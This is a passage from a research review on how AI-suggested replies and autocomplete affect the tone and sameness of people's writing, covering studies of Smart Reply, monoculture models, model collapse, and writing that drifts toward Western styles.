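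If the average effect of defaults applied to suggested replies, the default setting would matter a good deal. Suppose half of users would turn suggestions on themselves, and 77% would keep them if they were already on. If people with suggestions accept them in 14% of their messages, accepted suggestions would appear in 7% of all messages when the feature is off by default and about 11% when it is on. With *d* at 0.3, the shift in tone across all messages would grow from 0.021 to 0.032. Because the studies differ widely, the true effect of the default could be much larger or close to zero.

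Research on defaults applies less directly to the choice of wording, because in most default studies a person who does nothing gets the default option, whereas a person who ignores three suggested replies sends nothing. The suggested wording may still have an advantage when people reply quickly. Across four experiments and a pooled analysis, *The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults had the most influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. People often answer routine messages in a few seconds, though usually by choice rather than because of a time limit.

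### Algorithmic monoculture

Each person who accepts a suggestion may be making a sensible choice, but the combined result may not be good for people collectively. Economists and computer scientists study this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

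Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The central theoretical result follows from this setup, without a disease or other shock.

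If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If they use their own evaluators, who rank the candidates independently, the second firm often gets its own first choice. Under conditions that common models of ranking satisfy, this independence is valuable because when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second.

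When an algorithm is just accurate enough to be worth adopting, a firm that switches to it gains almost nothing, because the extra accuracy barely makes up for the lost independence. But the firm now picks the best candidate more reliably when it goes first, which leaves a weaker pool for its rival. Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people in total if neither used it. How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in one hiring model and concludes that the danger there does not seem severe.

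This result depends on rivalry between firms, since only one can hire a given candidate. Email has no such rivalry because any number of people can write "Sounds good!" But the gap between private and collective effects remains, since a person deciding whether to tap a suggested reply has no reason to consider how it affects the variety of everyone's mail. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models this gap by comparing how far each writer would choose to conform to a common style with how much conformity would be best for the whole group. It calls the resulting loss of diversity the "price of monoculture."

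Competition can limit sameness when writing like everyone else puts the writer at a disadvantage. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses the word game Scattergories, in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player who sees a rival using ChatGPT has a reason to use something else. Raghavan proves that stronger competition leads to more varied answers, although they are still less varied than would be best for the players as a group. A job applicant may face this pressure, since a letter that reads like all the others is less likely to stand out, but someone confirming a meeting does not and may even benefit from using the phrase everyone expects.

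Competition between companies limits the rise in similarity only if their assistants write differently. Suppose four equally popular assistants share the market, with a similarity of 0.40 between texts from the same assistant and 0.27 between texts from different ones. If half of all texts were written with an assistant, mean similarity would rise by about 0.03, compared with 0.055 if everyone used the same assistant. If all four wrote alike, the rise would still be 0.055.

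The evidence is mixed on how similar different models' answers are. Raghavan found that switching to another model changed the answers far more than rewording the request did. But *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports heavy overlap between models. When 25 models answered the same open-ended request 50 times each, a set of the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-analysed that work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But many people might have chosen a river too, and the researchers consider the broader claim unproven, partly because nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

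### When assisted text trains the next model

Sourati and colleagues fear feedback that combines two loops, which Liapis and Panagopoulos separate. The first runs through training. If a successor to Smart Reply were trained on sent mail, it would learn partly from its predecessor's suggestions, unless engineers removed them. The second loop is social and runs through people's habits. It needs no retraining, and it also determines what text is available to train later models.

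Suppose 40% of people end their messages with "Thanks", 35% with "Best wishes" and 25% with "Cheers". A service suggests the most common ending, and senders accept it in 10% of messages regardless of what they would have typed. The share of "Thanks" rises to 46% (nine tenths of 40%, plus 10%). If people's own habits stay the same, it remains at 46% however often the service retrains. If their habits instead come to match the messages around them, each round starts from a higher share, and "Thanks" reaches 65% after five rounds and 79% after ten.

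Few conventions would spread so smoothly. Most emails are read by one person and then archived, so the wording may not last long enough to influence anyone. Liapis and Panagopoulos expect more lasting effects where an organisation puts the wording into templates or style guides. They also cite a preprint which found that words typical of language models had become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release.

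Retraining can do further damage when a model writes all the text rather than just a sign-off. Researchers call this model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare expressions. A phrase that occurs once in 10,000 messages has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample may never produce it, and a successor trained only on that model's output could not learn it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how such errors build up over generations and cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps the process stable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed proportions appear not to be enough, and treats the amount required as an open question. Email that people still type themselves would therefore slow or prevent collapse, if developers can tell it from assisted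 email.

Users also affect the loop by choosing what to send. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) warns that a model's varied output can narrow over time if retraining keeps favouring text that satisfies a single preference, and proposes alternating between conflicting preferences to avoid this. A service that retrained only on the replies people tapped most would run that risk. Preferences may change as well. In the loop studied in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the text users select alters what they and others later prefer. Someone who receives "Thanks!" every day might begin to find a plain "Thanks" cold, and would then choose the exclamation mark more often.

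### What the formulas leave out

People are more likely to accept a suggestion that is close to what they already meant to say, so a researcher can't find *d* by comparing the average suggestion with the average typed message. Suggestions might be 0.3 warmer than ordinary mail, while the ones people accept are only 0.1 warmer than the words they replaced. The shift in tone would then be 0.014 instead of 0.042. The shift is smaller still when people tone down a suggestion before sending it, although someone who keeps most of a draft may still send something quite different from what they would have written alone.

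A rejected suggestion adds nothing to the first term of the tone formula. The priming and alignment that Hancock and colleagues predicted both count as spillover. Hohenstein and colleagues found signs that the messages recipients typed themselves became warmer, but they found no clear effect from seeing suggestions without using them.

The formula assumes that the similarity of each of the three kinds of pairs stays fixed, but people may respond to what others write. If they imitate assisted text, their unassisted messages also grow more alike, and the convergence exceeds the formula's estimate. People who notice that a phrase has become a sign of AI may instead stop using it, which makes their writing less like assisted writing. If this lowered the similarity of mixed pairs from 0.27 to 0.25, the rise in similarity at 10% use would fall from 0.007 to about 0.003, but the rise at 50% use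 would still be 0.045.

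## Whether suggestions change the tone of conversations

Suggested replies tend to be more positive than what people write themselves, and in experiments the tone of the suggestions has sometimes carried over into what people sent. It is much less certain that the suggestions in commercial products make conversations warmer than they would be without suggestions. In the largest experiments on suggested replies, partners gave better ratings to people who used suggestions, but worse ratings to people they suspected of using them.

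### How positive the suggestions are

In 2018, Hohenstein and Jung found that 43.8% of the suggested replies in Google's messaging app Allo were positive and only 3.95% were negative. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can't Reply with That*, cite these figures and point out that people everywhere use positive words more often than negative ones, so some positivity in the suggestions is normal.

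Robertson and colleagues also examined logs from the web version of Microsoft Outlook, which covered more than 8.3 million suggestions shown to North American users in May and June 2019. Outlook picked its suggestions from a curated list of frequent replies. The suggestions it showed were shorter and more positive than the list as a whole, and the ones people clicked were shorter and more positive still, though by a smaller margin. The positivity came partly from the ranking and partly from users' choices. But the correlation between a reply's positivity and its clicks was only 0.08, and it disappeared when the researchers scored the replies with a different word list.

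### Positive phrases and restaurant reviews

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, found that suggested phrases can lean positive even when the training data is balanced to prevent it. They trained a phrase-prediction system on Yelp restaurant reviews, using equal numbers for each rating from one star to five, and compared its suggestions with what reviewers had written at the same point. Human raters judged the suggestion at the start of a sentence more positive than the original in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear bias. Arnold and colleagues could not fully explain the result, but noted that even one-star reviews contain favourable phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me".

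Next they asked 38 people to write four reviews each on their phones, about good and bad experiences at places they had chosen beforehand. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. The instructions called the phrases "shortcuts" so that nobody would take them as hints about what to write.

Human raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews written with the positive keyboard averaged 1.22, and the others averaged 0.98. If the keyboards had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.0007. The gap was about three quarters of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's rating of the restaurant. Negative content did not change measurably.

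This study is good evidence that suggestions can change the tone of writing, because the same people used both keyboards and human raters judged the results. It does not show how much an ordinary keyboard changes tone, since nobody wrote without suggestions. Even the "negative" keyboard offered phrases that were slightly positive on average, which may be why negative content did not rise. Participants also commented more favourably on the positive keyboard, so a company choosing between the two by user satisfaction would probably have picked it.

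Mieczkowski and colleagues (2021) had about 35 pairs of strangers do a matching task over chat, in which one person, the director, described abstract shapes for the other to identify. The researchers gave some directors Google's suggested replies and told them to use these whenever they appeared. Mieczkowski told Stanford HAI that those directors' messages were more positive overall. But according to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), the positivity did not carry over into the messages people wrote themselves. Because the directors were following instructions, the experiment can't show how much the tone changes when people are free to ignore the suggestions.

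### When people can choose whether to tap

In the first experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, 219 pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chatted for about seven minutes about the unfair rejection of their work. Each pair had to agree on the three best changes the site could make. The researchers decided at random, separately for each person, whether the app would show suggestions from Google's system, so some pairs had suggestions for both people, some for only one, and some for neither. Participants who saw suggestions could choose whether to use them.

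Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people who had them available sent about 10% more messages a minute. Their messages were also 0.026 more positive on the scale from -1 to 1 (P = 0.042). If the whole shift came from the suggestions they sent, each suggestion was on average about 0.18 more positive than the message it replaced (0.026 divided by 0.143). When the researchers scored only the messages people had typed, the difference fell to 0.019 and could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.18).

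Measuring the effect on the other person takes an extra step. It would be misleading to compare people who tapped many suggestions with people who tapped few, because the two groups may differ in other ways. An impatient person, for instance, might tap more often and also seem colder. Random access solves this problem, since people with and without suggestions should be equally patient on average. Their partners did not know who had access or which messages were suggestions. If partners still rate the people with access as more cooperative, the likely reason is the suggestions those people sent. The effect of use is then

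effect of use = difference in ratings / difference in share of messages that are suggestions

Suppose access to suggested replies raises the share of suggested messages from zero to 14% and raises a rating by one point. The estimated effect of going from no suggested messages to only suggested messages is then 1/0.14, or about seven points. This instrumental variable estimate assumes that access affects the partner only through the suggestions people send. That assumption fails if ignored suggestions also prime what people type, as Hancock and colleagues predicted.

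By this method, using suggestions improved the partner's ratings of the user's cooperation (P = 0.018) and affiliation, a measure of how friendly and warm someone seems (P = 0.007). It had no clear effect on ratings of dominance. Switching completely to suggestions would raise affiliation by an estimated 21.8 points on a scale from about -14.5 to 14.5, but this is not a realistic prediction because it extrapolates far beyond how most people used the feature. At 14% use, the estimated increase is about three points, with a margin of error of roughly two points.

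One person's use of suggestions also made the other person's messages more positive (P = 0.045). The effect remained when the researchers scored only what the other person had typed (P = 0.031). This is the clearest sign of spillover in either experiment. At 14% use, the effect on typed messages is about 0.03 on the sentiment scale.

Several of these P-values are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Hohenstein and colleagues tested how a partner's use of suggested replies affected five outcomes: speed, sentiment, cooperation, affiliation and dominance. A common correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to 0.01, and only the affiliation result would pass. But the researchers registered the study in advance, which leaves less room to choose favourable analyses afterwards.

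### When the suggestions are deliberately positive or negative

In the second experiment, 291 pairs discussed a policy issue. Both people in each pair received either Google's suggestions, a positive set with replies such as "I can't agree more", a negative set with replies such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. Conversations with the negative set were less positive than those with the positive set, by 0.35 standard deviations (P = 0.007), and less positive than those with Google's suggestions, by 0.32 (P = 0.018). Google's suggestions and the positive set had about the same effect. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with no suggestions (P = 0.58).

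In the 2021 preprint, Hohenstein and colleagues reported 299 pairs and wrote that Google's suggestions and the positive set made conversations more positive than negative suggestions or none, by 0.35 standard deviations. The published paper gives the same statistics for the positive set against the negative set alone. In the preprint, they also checked the result with a second word list, but that measure added positive and negative emotion words together, so a higher score could mean that a conversation was more emotional without being warmer.

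People offered negative replies had less positive conversations than people offered positive ones, so the tone of suggestions can matter. Google's suggestions may also have made conversations warmer than typing alone, but the published figures do not establish this. The first experiment found a small shift in that direction, but the second does not clearly support it.

When the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the second experiment's data, the differences between the four conditions almost disappeared (P = 0.78). The change in tone came from the suggested replies people tapped, and the spillover seen in the first experiment did not reappear. *Human 2.0*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, states that the effects persisted after the researchers excluded AI-generated text, which is true of one result from the first experiment but not of the second experiment.

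In both experiments, paid strangers did a single task on desktop computers. The workers shared a grievance, which probably left little room for conflict, and they had no history together or usual way of talking to each other. Friends might notice a change in tone that strangers would miss, or might ignore it because they know each other well. Email is also slower than live chat, so the sender has more time to reword a suggestion and the recipient has more time to think about the message.

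The sentiment scores are another weakness. Hohenstein and colleagues used VADER, a program that looks words up in a scored list and applies a few rules. Robertson and colleagues noticed that it rates "great" as more positive than "fantastic" or "excellent", so the score goes up when someone tones down "fantastic" to "great". When Robertson and colleagues scored the Outlook suggestions with VADER and another word list, the overall scores correlated at only 0.42 and the negative scores at only 0.10. A current language model might judge the tone of the conversations better, but outsiders can't test this because Hohenstein and colleagues promised participants that the raw conversations would stay confidential.

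### Whether the tone fits the occasion

An average score also can't show whether a reply suits the message it answers. Robertson and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, who described suggested refusals that seemed curt and suggested replies that were too cheerful for bad news. One gave the example of "that's great news" being suggested as an answer to an email about a death. Only one remarked on how positive the suggestions were in general, and that person did not mind.

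To test such problems more systematically, Robertson and colleagues wrote 132 short emails with flawed replies, most of them taken or adapted from a real email service. They varied who had sent the email and asked 259 paid judges whether they would send each reply as it was. The judges would have sent 35.6% unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. This difference of four percentage points was small given how much the interviewees had emphasized relationships. One had said that "Hi" was fine for a mother but not for a boss.

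The reply's content mattered much more. The judges considered emotionally mismatched replies the least appropriate, such as "That's too bad" in answer to news of good health. When editing, they made effusive replies less positive, added apologies to rude ones, and were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. The replies were deliberately flawed, so they do not show how often real suggestions go wrong. But the edits suggest that people who edit suggestions would undo some of the change in tone.

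A positive suggestion can also change what a message commits someone to. Robertson and colleagues imagine a person who asks whether a talk went well and receives the reply "Yes, it was perfect", and a worker who answers a request for weekend work with "Yes, absolutely". The first reply might be a white lie and the second a promise the worker regrets, but sentiment analysis would score both as positive.

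### Suggestions from language models

Designers can instruct a language model to use a particular tone. BYU News' *AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people discussed gun control with someone who held the opposite view. An AI tool occasionally offered one person in each chat a more polite or friendlier version of a message without changing its content. Participants accepted 2,742 of these rewordings, and the quality of the conversations improved.

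This result is compatible with the weak effect of Google's suggestions. The AI tool was meant to make people politer, and it did so in arguments, where there was plenty of room for improvement. Google's system predicted likely replies in conversations between people who had little reason to quarrel. Whether a drafting tool makes ordinary email warmer may therefore depend on its instructions and on how tense the conversation already is.

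*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) tested how readers judged replies written with help from GPT-3, an early large language model. Readers rated helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies written with whole-message suggestions averaged 0.69, while replies that people wrote alone averaged 0.57. Replies written with sentence-by-sentence suggestions scored about the same as unaided ones. When readers knew that AI had been involved, the whole-message score fell only to 0.65, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.08). These readers evidently cared more about getting a good answer than about who had worded it, though helpfulness scores don't measure warmth.

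### What people think when they suspect a suggestion

After the first experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, participants rated how often they thought their partner had used suggested replies, from "never" to "always". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use, which explained about 5% of the variation in them. Yet the more suggestions participants thought their partner had used, the less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant they rated that partner, even after the researchers accounted for how many suggestions the partner had really sent.

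People tended to rate their partners higher when the partners used suggested replies, but lower when they suspected them of doing so. One explanation is that recipients liked the warmer wording when they thought it was the sender's own, but resented it when they thought it was a suggestion. The evidence for the resentment is weaker, because the researchers randomly assigned who had access to suggestions, but not who was suspected of using them. People who already found a partner cold may have then decided that the messages sounded automatic.

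Later experiments avoid this problem by telling readers who or what wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), readers wrote down their first impressions of a sender, and software counted the positive words and subtracted the negative ones. The average score was 0.110 when readers learned that a person had written the message and 0.029 when they learned that AI had, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. When readers were told nothing, the average was 0.114, so they judged senders about as favourably as readers who knew a person had written the message.

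Even readers who were explicitly left unsure whether a person or AI had written the message averaged 0.099, only about 14% of the way from the human score to the AI score. They responded as if they thought there was a one-in-seven chance that AI had written it. So most people may face no social penalty for using suggestions, as long as nothing makes the recipient suspicious.

In a study of Airbnb host profiles by Hancock and colleagues, described by Stanford HAI, readers trusted the profiles equally whether they believed that people had written them or that AI had helped. But when readers believed they were looking at a mixture, they lost trust in any profile that seemed formulaic or odd. Suggested replies are formulaic by design, so someone who types "Sounds good!" by hand could arouse the same suspicion. Kadoma (2026) reports that suspicion of AI use can also harm judgments of job performance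 and hiring outcomes, whether or not the person used it.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that the lower ratings occur because people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Its first study asked participants how likely a warm or a cold person would be to send an apology or an accusation, with or without an AI label. An apology normally suggests that the sender cares, but less strongly if software may have supplied the words. By the same reasoning, an AI label could make an accusation less damaging to the sender's reputation.

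People may also shift blame to the software during a real exchange. NSF's *AI as mediator* reports that people having difficult conversations trusted the suggested replies more than they trusted each other. Hohenstein and Jung, who ran the study, found that people assigned the AI some of the blame they would otherwise have placed on their partner. This could protect a relationship after a badly worded reply, but it could also let the sender avoid responsibility for choosing it.

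Much of the research on labels relies on imagined situations, and people may react differently in their own relationships. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites a study of email in which readers trusted writers less after learning that AI was involved, though the readers' stated opinions about AI did not always match their reactions. Everyone interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) had used AI for advice on communicating with others. A few found it insincere when other people did the same, but most saw it as a sign of effort. One participant nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her.

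Senders also disagree. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants replied to emails by answering questions from an AI, which then drafted the message. One said the better wording made the relationship feel closer, while another "barely thought about the counterpart" because the task had become choosing options. Tapping a suggested reply is more like the second experience. It takes far less effort than asking for advice about a relationship, so a recipient who recognises a suggested reply has less reason to see it as a sign of care.

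## Whether people who share an assistant write more alike

In most experiments, people who write with the same assistant produce more similar texts than people who write alone. The average change tends to be small, and it depends on the model and how much of the work people leave to it. In some experiments, suggestions appear as people type, much as they do in Gmail by default. In others, people ask a model for ideas or discuss a draft with a chatbot.

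### Suggestions that appear as people type

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, tested the ordinary phone keyboard, which shows three suggested words above the keys. They asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each and promised a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions. The keyboard always showed suggestions for four of the captions, never for another four, and for the remaining four only when the model's confidence was high.

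A word counted as unpredictable if it was not among the model's three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. This test works for any text, including captions typed with no suggestions on the screen. Those captions averaged 6.7 unpredictable words, about one more than captions written with suggestions always visible. They were also slightly longer, at 14.6 words compared with 13.9.

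Arnold and colleagues think suggestions did this in two ways. Some writers took an easier word, such as "man" where they might have typed "hitter" or "baseball player". Others may have skipped a word, as when someone about to type "a green tennis court" might see "tennis" above the keys, tap it and leave out "green". The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits their finding that captions written with suggestions seemed to contain fewer adjectives, especially colours.

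The keyboard that hid its less confident suggestions most resembles Gmail's Smart Compose, which also shows nothing when its confidence is below a threshold. Captions written with that keyboard still had 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than captions written without suggestions, so showing suggestions less often did not remove the effect.

Writing can be predictable without resembling other people's writing, and Arnold and colleagues did not compare different people's captions. Because everyone had the same model, captions full of the words it predicted probably had more in common, but that is an inference. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021), people who wrote captions with a model that rewrote parts of their drafts used more varied wording than people who wrote alone. But the assisted captions were easier for a language model to predict, and their predictability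 varied less. The paper interprets this as a sign that different people's writing became more similar, though two captions can be equally predictable and have no words in common.

*Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) cites an earlier study of business email in which suggestions led people to use more "standard" phrases.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared writing by 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

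The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the participants to write with autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever the writer paused, up to ten suggested words appeared in grey, and the writer could press Tab to accept them. The model's input included the topic and the text typed so far, but not where the writer lived or any request for American suggestions.

Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, yet suggestions made up 53% of the text in the average Indian essay and 42% in the average American one. Those shares are far higher than Google's last published figures imply for ordinary email. The experiment shows what can happen when people rely heavily on autocomplete, and lighter use should have a much smaller effect.

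With autocomplete, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, or 0.44 standard deviations, on a scale where 1 means identical. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The significance tests make these results look more certain than they are, because they treat every pair of essays as separate evidence although nearly 7,000 pairs came from 118 people.

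Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other to measure how far each group had moved toward the other. Indians who used autocomplete wrote more like unassisted Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans who used it wrote more like unassisted Indians by only 0.12.

The most striking result came from the email task, for which the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written each email. It was right for 83% of emails written without autocomplete and 60% of those written with it. Guessing that every assisted email came from India would have been right 55% of the time, so autocomplete had removed most of the clues. The emails didn't mention favourite foods or festivals that could identify the writer's country, which suggests that tone and phrasing had changed. The most common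 suggestions included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". The exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain because there were only 53 unassisted and 65 assisted emails.

Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Indian writers' vocabulary became more varied within each essay and reached the American writers' level. Someone who read only one essay might have noticed an improvement but not that the essays were growing more alike.

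### What disappeared from the Indian essays

Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without autocomplete described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and making rangolis, patterns drawn on the ground, while those who used it tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Agarwal and colleagues also list firecrackers among the details lost with autocomplete, though an assisted essay they reprint mentions both fireworks and diyas, or oil lamps. In the essays on biryani, a spiced rice dish, one unassisted writer explained that the Malabar style uses nutmeg and is served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. An assisted writer praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and said it melts in the mouth.

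The suggestions had less effect on which subjects people chose than on how they described them. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Three of the 36 Indians with autocomplete wrote about sushi, and none of the 24 without it did. But the share who chose Christmas was nearly the same, at 14% with autocomplete and 13% without. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with autocomplete and 54% without, a difference of only a few people. Most participants ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they liked.

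Indians finished each task 35% faster with autocomplete and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that Americans benefited more is based on dividing a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Anyone who accepts many suggestions scores poorly on that measure, even if each one saves them as much time as it would save someone else. Indians modified at least one accepted suggestion in 64% of tasks and Americans in 59%, which is a small difference but better evidence that Indians faced an extra burden.

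### Help that people ask for

In the next group of experiments, suggestions appeared only when the writer requested them. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but had trained InstructGPT further using human ratings of its answers. When writing with a model, writers pressed Tab to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay, but could reject all the suggestions.

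The researchers had a language model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of those lists overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the rise with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The phrase "keep up with the news" appeared 6 times in essays written alone and 14 times in those written with InstructGPT.

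Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from either model, and each model supplied about a third of the text. Since the amount of help was about the same, the difference in variety must come from what the models suggested. InstructGPT's five continuations were much more alike than GPT-3's, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11. A shared assistant doesn't have to reduce variety as much as InstructGPT did, although GPT-3 may also have reduced it by an amount too small to detect in 100 essays.

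Padmakumar and He also found that, within a session, the words people typed themselves were no more repetitive when a model was helping. The extra sameness came from the model's inserted text. Repeated use over months might change people's own habits, but the experiment could not test that.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested help that came earlier, before people began to write. They asked 293 people for eight-sentence stories suitable for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and 88% of the people who could request an idea did so.

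Independent readers rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from GPT-4 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story seemed) than unaided stories. The weakest writers gained most. But stories written with access to GPT-4's ideas were also closer to the average of the other stories in their group, by 0.9 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.7 points with up to five. These changes are small, but the scores of unaided stories spanned only about eight points. Writers seem to have anchored on GPT-4's ideas, since their stories were about 5% more similar to those ideas than unaided stories were.

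Similar results appear when people generate ideas rather than write prose. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people brainstormed with ChatGPT. Each person came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model had suggested similar ones to different users.

### What newer experiments repeat and qualify

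The models in all these experiments are now old. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, some alone and some with one of the two assistants, which commented on the draft in a chat window. The assistants improved the essays' quality and raised the average similarity of their ideas from 0.735 to 0.748, a statistically significant but very small change (P = 0.033).

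The two assistants were told to offer suggestions rather than solutions, in messages of at most 50 words. The writers still had to produce most of the wording, which may be why the effect was so small. The analysis covers 247 of the 419 people recruited, and the researchers suspect that many of the rest were automated accounts. If some people in the group without an assistant secretly used a chatbot, the true effect would be larger than measured.

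Inoshita and colleagues examined the opposite extreme, in which the model rewrites everything. No students used AI in the study, which had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays on two topics under three instructions. The first was simply to improve the essay, the second asked for stronger arguments, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every version on several features. The table shows how the variance, or spread, of the rewrites' scores differed from that of the originals.

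| Feature | "Improve" | Specific instructions | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Unusual structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Logical connections became more uniform under every instruction. Under the plain request to improve, the weakest third of essays rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale and the best third from 3.5 to 4.1, a convergence few teachers would regret. Depth of argument became more uniform under the two vague instructions but more varied under the specific one, so the same model could narrow or widen the range depending on the instruction.

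Two essays can be equally well connected and have nothing else in common, so similar scores don't necessarily mean similar essays. The scoring model also came from the same company as the rewriting model, and may have detected some kinds of variety better than others. The study is most relevant to drafting tools with a button that improves a message, since most people who press it give no specific instructions. The study cannot show what happens when someone reads the result and changes it back.

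People can preserve some variety by making the early decisions themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* reports on short stories that went through planning, writing, reviewing and revising. On a diversity scale where 0 means identical stories, the final versions averaged 0.53 when people did every stage and 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did them all. Compared with the all-AI stories, those that a person planned and the model completed were more diverse, and readers rated them about as creative. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories did not become significantly more alike in genre as long as people took part in finding ideas and outlining.

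Both results support Burtch's view that the parts of a text that people specify stay varied, though someone who types only "decline politely" into a drafting tool specifies very little.

### Why a shared assistant narrows the range

An assistant makes people's writing more alike when it suggests the same words to different people more often than they would have chosen the same words themselves. Suppose 60% of people open a request with "I hope you're well" and 40% with "Quick question". Two people writing alone will choose the same opening 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If an assistant suggests the openings at random in the same proportions and everyone accepts, two people will still have the same opening 52% of the time.

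Training on human ratings can upset this balance. If most raters slightly prefer the more polite opening, the trained model may offer it 90% of the time instead of 60%. Two users would then receive the same opening 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). "Quick question" can become rare even if no rater dislikes it. Padmakumar and He found that InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied than GPT-3's, and this example is a simplified picture of that result.

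The way a product selects its suggestions can have the same effect without any ratings. Padmakumar and He used settings that made both models choose words fairly randomly, whereas Smart Compose shows only the continuation its model assigns the highest probability. In the example, everyone would see the 60% option, "I hope you're well". GPT-3's mild effect is therefore weak evidence that inline autocomplete also has a mild effect, even when the underlying model wasn't trained on ratings.

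Context counteracts convergence. GPT-4o first suggested pizza and Christmas, but it switched to Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context. Agarwal and colleagues also found that participants accepted 9% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 16% in the last third, by which point the model had more of the writer's own words to follow. A routine email often has no such context. Many messages could begin "Hi Anna, I", and the model's best guess will be much the same for all of them.

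None of these experiments tested suggested replies, where the user taps a button before typing anything. By the same reasoning, convergence in wording could be stronger there. In a system like Smart Reply, each tap replaces whatever the person would have typed with a stock sentence that many others also send. But the buttons would make little difference if most of those people would have typed "Sounds good" anyway. Finding out would require a comparison with people who don't have the buttons.

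### How different the assistants are from one another

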